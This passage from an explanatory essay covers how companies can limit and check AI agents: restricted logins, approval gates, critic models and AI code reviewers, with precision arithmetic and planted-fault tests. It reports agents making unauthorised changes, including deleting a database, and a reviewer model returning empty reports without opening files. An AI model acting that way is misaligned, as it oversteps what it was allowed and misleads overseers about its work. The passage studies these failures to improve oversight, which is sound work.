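A comparison finds damage only afterwards, so it makes sense to limit what an agent can do. Listing the commands it may use restricts it little. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that agents working with the business software ServiceNow used a single command, curl, for 97.3% of their actions. Curl sends requests over the network, and an agent that may use it can do anything its login allows. It is therefore better to limit the login's permissions, as the deletion of PocketOS's database also suggests.

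For the export, the company could give the system a login that can read the customer table and create files in the private folder, but can't delete anything or install packages. This would have prevented all three problems, though the system could still have leaked the data it had to read.

Reversible actions limit the damage when permissions are too broad. The company could set the server to keep deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days, much like Railway's 48-hour delay for deletions. The PocketOS incident alone can't show how often such a delay helps. A recycle bin also can't undo a message that someone has already read. In SABENCH, about half of the runs with unauthorised changes (169 of 337) had effects visible outside the company.

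An agent can also ask the user before it acts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two instructions on 115 of its tasks, 45 of them ambiguous. One required the agent to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside or changing something the user hadn't named. The other required it to list all its intended changes before making any, which resembles writing a modifies clause for its own work.

| Model | Instruction | Runs with unauthorised changes | Goal reached |
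|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | none | 18.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | ask first | 5.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | list changes | 13.0% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | none | 25.2% | 93.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | ask first | 12.2% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | list changes | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | none | 24.3% | 97.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | ask first | 7.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | list changes | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Asking first reduced the number of runs with unauthorised changes by between half and almost three quarters. For GPT-5.4, the number fell from 21 to 6, but the model also reached the goal in 19 fewer tasks. Part of that drop in completed tasks is probably artificial, because nobody answered the agent's questions. A real user could have said yes, and the agent would have carried on. Listing the changes led to a smaller drop in completed tasks, but its benefit was statistically clear only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

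Both instructions worked only if the agent followed them, and some unauthorised changes were still made. A company could enforce approval in software instead. The agent would declare the scope of its work in advance, and the server would block any change outside that scope until a person approved it. For the export, the employee would have to approve or refuse the public folder, the package and the deletion before any of them took effect. She would probably refuse the deletion at once, but she could judge the folder only if she knew from the message that anyone on the internet could open it.

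## Searching for harm without using the request as the standard

Permissions, approvals and comparisons of states all concern what an AI system changed, so they would not reveal the customer name that a spreadsheet runs as a formula. To find that problem, an overseer needs a second check, in which she asks what is wrong with the output, whether or not it meets the request. This check produces suspicions, and somebody has to decide which are right.

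### Lists, classifiers and critics

The simplest form is a fixed list of hazards. For the export, it might cover files in public folders, deleted files, new packages and cells that begin with an equals sign. A short program could check for all four in seconds, and the company could use the same list for its next export. But Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), drawing on their work at Airbnb, point out in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* that such tools find only what people have programmed them to find. The tools miss flaws that depend on how one company's systems fit together, such as who is allowed to see which customer's data.

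A harm classifier is a model trained to estimate how likely an output is to belong to a category such as nudity or violence. It can recognise pictures unlike any its developers have seen, but only in the categories they chose. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, sent harmful prompts to several image generators. FLUX1.1-Pro, which has an image checker for offensive or dangerous content, blocked 99.5% of the sexual prompts and 97.0% of the violent ones, but only 11.5% of the prompts that violated copyright and 10.0% of those about individuals' private information. The checker for Stable Diffusion 3.5 compares each picture with a fixed set of mostly sexual concepts, and it blocked 3.0% of all the harmful prompts.

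A critic model is a language model that reads the output and describes anything wrong with it in ordinary sentences, such as "Anyone on the internet can open this file." A person then checks each finding. Because a critic model has no fixed categories, it is the only one of the three forms that could find a harm nobody had listed, but it can also report harms that don't exist.

### The first critic models

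In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Paid reviewers looked for as many flaws as they could, and found about 50% more when they were shown eight of the model's criticisms. They objected to 78% of model-written summaries with this help, compared with 54% without it.

Some summaries contained a flaw that a writer had deliberately made hard to notice. Reviewers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. They didn't seem to accept many more false criticisms when they had help, since the writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't.

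Most of the model's criticisms were about omissions from the summaries, which a fidelity check can't detect. But some of these omissions meant that a summary didn't meet the request, because each summary was supposed to cover a particular topic.

The model was better at judging whether a summary had a flaw than at describing the flaw. It could apparently detect some problems that it didn't put into words. The model might therefore catch more flaws by answering yes or no than by writing a criticism, but a person can't check a "yes" that comes without an explanation.

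McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug and then rated several criticisms of the altered code. OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each example. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred model-written criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases.

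CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. A longer criticism makes more claims, so it is more likely to include the real bug, but also an invented one. The researchers could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter criticisms, but they didn't know which setting was best. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, often by deleting comments, the edited criticisms were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer false claims.

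In another experiment, a simpler version of CriticGPT checked answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without criticism, the rating dropped substantially in only 6% of cases.

### AI reviewers in 2025 and 2026

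AI companies now offer critics as products that review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day in October 2025. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. OpenAI lets the reviewer miss somewhat more problems in order to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. Letting the reviewer read the whole project and run code helped it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

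Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. The reviewer found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 problems. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, according to InfoQ (2026).

These figures describe what the reviewers reported, but measuring what they miss requires code with known bugs. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 pull requests from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that somebody later fixed. The best reviewers found about a third of these bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that only asked its developers whether the comments were helpful might be very satisfied with it.

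Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested security reviewers on vulnerabilities in Airbnb's code that outside researchers, hired testers and the company's own engineers had confirmed. Some reviews covered the pull request that introduced the flaw, and others covered the project as it was just before the repair. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, which has 265 real changes to programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of them introduced a vulnerability, and a few were repairs that failed to remove one.

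| Known faults | Number | Best reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in open-source pull requests | 174 | GPT-5-mini, revising its own review | 34% |
| Vulnerabilities in Airbnb's pull requests | 40 | GPT-5.5 | 52% |
| Vulnerabilities in Airbnb's existing code | 49 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% |
| Vulnerabilities in SecPRBench | 265 | Grok 4.6 | 78% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the code, models and scoring all differ. Newer models do better on the same material. On SecPRBench, GPT-6 Sol found 76.2% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8%.

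In 68% of the misses on SecPRBench, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the vulnerability but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a reference to memory that the program later frees. All eight models that reviewed the change reported a problem in that file, but four of them reported that the program never frees the memory.

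When a model at Airbnb missed a vulnerability in a pull request, it usually reported nothing at all (74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model). Under the instructions for pull requests, missing a theoretical problem was better than raising a false alarm. Claude Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files. The instructions for existing code were less strict and required a more thorough search, and every model found a larger share of the flaws there. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the strictness may explain only part of the difference in results.

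*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers were instead told to use the request as the standard. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a later recheck showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. The models were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a serious functional defect, and to treat security remarks as feedback rather than grounds for rejection. Even in the best of nine settings, the model accepted 45% of the wrong patches, though for 32 of the 55 the request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Under these rules, a reviewer who noticed the export's public folder could mention it and still approve the code.

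### 630 alarms for 140 harmful outputs

Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs that have passed their conformance checks, and 200 of them are harmful. A critic has a recall of 70% and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless outputs. The result is:

real finds: 0.70 × 200 = 140
false alarms: 0.05 × 9,800 = 490
precision: 140 / (140 + 490) = 22%

The company has to examine 630 alarms, and more than three quarters of them are false. Only 5% of harmless outputs raise an alarm, but there are 49 times as many harmless outputs as harmful ones. Another 60 harmful outputs raise no alarm.

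If b is the share of harmful outputs, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Change | Real finds | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 490 | 22% |
| Recall of 90% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| False alarm rate of 1% | 140 | 98 | 59% |
| Only 20 harmful outputs | 14 | 499 | 3% |

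The last row shows that the better the outputs become, the less an alarm means, even if the critic stays the same.

Whether 22% is good enough depends on what is at stake. Trębacz and colleagues want a finding to be worth more than it costs, and they express its value as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking an alarm takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes through the interruption. If 22% of alarms are real and each real one saves ten hours of repair work, the average alarm saves 0.22 × 600 − 15 − 0.78 × 5 ≈ 113 minutes. If a real alarm saves only one hour, the average alarm loses about 6 minutes, and the company would do better to ignore the critic. It therefore makes sense to tolerate many false alarms about leaked customer data and very few about untidy code. Developers can also tolerate more false alarms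 when they use a critic to train a model, since nobody has to read each one.

False alarms can shut down a reporting channel. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the curl project permanently stopped offering rewards for vulnerability reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Adding more critics may not help, because they can all make the same mistake. In one case from the same paper, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to refute the others, agreed that OpenSSL had a vulnerability, but a single practical test showed that it didn't exist.

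### Whether the critic should see the request

Hiding the request from the critic would prevent it from excusing the public folder on the grounds that the employee got what she asked for. But the request may also be evidence of what an output is for, and Cheng and colleagues measured how much that evidence matters for pictures.

Three vision-language models voted on whether each generated picture was harmful, once with the prompt and once without it, using the same pictures both times. For harmful prompts, the share of safe responses (refusals and pictures judged harmless) was higher when the models voted without the prompt, rising from 57.5% to 83.7% for Imagen-3 and from 19.5% to 70.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. One picture showed people around a table covered with building plans and flammable materials. It looks like an ordinary meeting unless one has read that they are preparing an arson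 attack.

The judges may have flagged too many pictures as harmful when they saw the prompt. Image generators don't always draw everything the prompt asks for, so a judge might flag a harmless picture because its prompt describes something harmful. Earlier results showed that image judges are unreliable in other ways too. But if seeing any prompt made the judges stricter, they should also have flagged more pictures made from harmless prompts. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of those pictures they flagged hardly changed.

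| Prompts | Pictures judged harmful, prompt shown | Pictures judged harmful, prompt withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80.5% | 29.3% |
| Harmless | 10.8% | 9.1% |

The harmful prompts in this experiment asked for something objectionable, which gave the judges a reason to be suspicious. The employee's request for a customer export is innocent and might reassure a critic, much as false assurances made the models tested by Liu and Gao miss more vulnerabilities. But a critic that doesn't know the request will raise unnecessary alarms. If the employee had asked the system to delete all exports older than a month, for example, the missing files would be no cause for concern. Trębacz and colleagues say that misread intentions are a common source of false alarms.

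A sensible compromise is to run the critic twice. In the first pass it gets only the output and its surroundings, and it lists everything that could harm someone. In the second it also gets the request and may add findings or explain existing ones, but it may not delete a finding merely because the output does what the user asked. A person then sees "The system deleted 12 old exports, as requested" and can quickly dismiss it. The second pass adds work, and the code experiments above don't show how much it would help, since they didn't compare reviews with and without the request.

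### Whether checking is easier than producing

Using critics makes sense only if finding faults in an output is easier than producing a faultless one. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended this idea in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). Once somebody points to a line of code and an input that makes it fail, confirming the bug is much easier than finding it was. Similarly, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can choose a phone they couldn't build. Leike acknowledged exceptions, especially in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

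The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that people choose their examples from tasks where checking is easy. Writing a program that stops is easy, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. In his everyday example, a buyer can tell at once that a chair holds her weight, but she may not notice that her chair, desk and screen force her neck into an awkward position. When her neck hurts hours later, she may not know why. He thinks the easily verified properties of a product usually don't include all the properties that matter.

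Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies that people can still delegate work despite the hard cases. If a program is so convoluted that nobody can tell whether it stops, the customer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often uncover fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. He accepts that it is hard to show that a large program is secure, because a flaw may be anywhere. But AI systems can look for flaws, and once one is found, others can usually confirm it quickly.

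Wentworth answers that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano responds that nobody would dare to write one either, and that a reasonable chance of catching each problem is enough to make delegation work.

Much of the disagreement comes from two different claims. Let x stand for a way in which an output o might harm someone, such as a particular input, reader or later event. An alarm claims that

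bad(o, x) for some x

and one example proves it. A clean report, if someone takes it as a guarantee, claims that

not bad(o, x) for every x

In the calculation above, Christiano and Leike are right about the 630 alarms, which people can check one by one. Wentworth's objection applies to the 9,370 outputs without an alarm, 60 of which are harmful. The chance that an output is harmful still falls from 2% to 0.64% when the critic raises no alarm. That risk may be low enough for a company's internal reports but far too high for software that controls a medical device. Leike says that a person can verify each bug an assistant finds and still miss others.

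Unlike a conformance check, which ends when someone has tested the last condition, a search for harm has no definite end, because nobody has a complete list of possible harms. The maintainers of storaged (2026), a group of Linux storage projects, noticed this when they had a language model review their code. The model stopped after reporting a certain number of problems, and when they fixed those and ran it again, it reported new ones. In the last round it found almost no real problems, and false alarms and nitpicks seemed to outnumber them.

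A reviewer could stop searching when another round is likely to take more effort than its findings are worth. Suppose a program has 16 flaws, and each round finds half of those that remain and raises four false alarms. The first round gives 8 real findings and 4 false ones, while the fourth gives 1 real and 4 false. It is reasonable to stop after the fourth round, even though one flaw remains.

Real searches can end worse, because some flaws stay hidden however often one repeats the search. On SecPRBench, all eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities. Had their misses been independent, the expected number, calculated by multiplying their miss rates, would have been about 0.05. The models evidently tend to miss the same flaws, so adding a ninth reviewer of the same kind would probably help little. Changing the review procedure can help somewhat. Anthropic's security review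 software, which runs the same model through a longer procedure, raised the recall of Claude Opus 5.5 by 7.7 percentage points. Of the 23 vulnerabilities that all eight models had missed, it finished reviewing 22 and found 6. It cost about ten times as much, and each of the six successful reports contained more than a dozen findings. OpenAI's Codex Security, however, lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported no findings at all.

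### Testing the check with planted faults

Before a company relies on a critic, it can test it on faults it has planted itself. Leike recommends a randomised trial in which each reviewer sees either an original answer or a version with a deliberate flaw, without knowing which, and has to find the flaw. To compare critics, some reviewers get help from one and others don't. For the six classes of harm, the company could proceed as follows:

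1. Collect outputs that passed their conformance checks and that experts consider harmless.
2. Plant one fault in each of several copies, such as a public folder, a deleted file or a missing caveat, and write down exactly what it is.
3. Confirm that the altered outputs still pass the conformance check.
4. Mix them with unaltered outputs and give them all to the critic.
5. Count a fault as found only if the critic describes the actual problem.

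The unaltered outputs give the false alarm rate. The fifth step prevents the critic from getting credit for a lucky guess. SecPRBench includes a repaired version of every change, and in about three quarters of the reviews of these versions, the critic still reported something where the flaw had been. Scoring by location would have counted all of those reports as successes.

Recall should be measured for each class separately. Suppose the company plants 40 faults of each kind and gets these results:

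| Class of harm | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested content | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Side effects | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Harmful property of the requested part | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| Omission or emphasis | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Harm to third parties | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Harm across many outputs | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| All | 128 of 240 | 53% |

The overall figure of 53% doesn't show that the critic finds nothing in that class. It finds nothing there because it reads one output at a time, so better instructions wouldn't help. The other figures are rough, since with 40 faults a measured recall of 70% is compatible with a true value between about 55% and 82%.

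Planted faults also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. Real faults from the past avoid this problem, but a collection of them can include only faults that somebody has already found. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri therefore call their collection incomplete by construction. They measure only recall, since a finding that matches no known vulnerability may still be correct. The test of how few resources OpenAI's reviewer needs to find known problems has the same limit.

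Neither method measures recall on classes of harm that nobody has thought of. If pₖ is the share of real harms that belong to class k and Rₖ is the critic's recall for that class, its recall in practice is

p₁R₁ + … + p₆R₆ + p₀R₀

where class 0 contains everything outside the known classes. Nobody can plant a fault without first having the idea for it, so R₀ has no measurement, and p₀ is unknown too. Suppose a fifth of all harms belong to class 0 and the rest divide equally among the other six. The critic's true recall could then be anywhere from 43% to 63%, depending on R₀.

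The company could have a separate team plant kinds of faults that the critic's developers never prepared it for. This would show how well the critic handles unfamiliar faults, though only ones the team had thought of. The company could also count the real faults found that nobody planted. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers with the model's help found 0.24 valid flaws per summary that the writer hadn't intended, compared with 0.18 without help. Such a count doesn't show what share of these flaws the reviewers found, because nobody knows how many the summaries contained.
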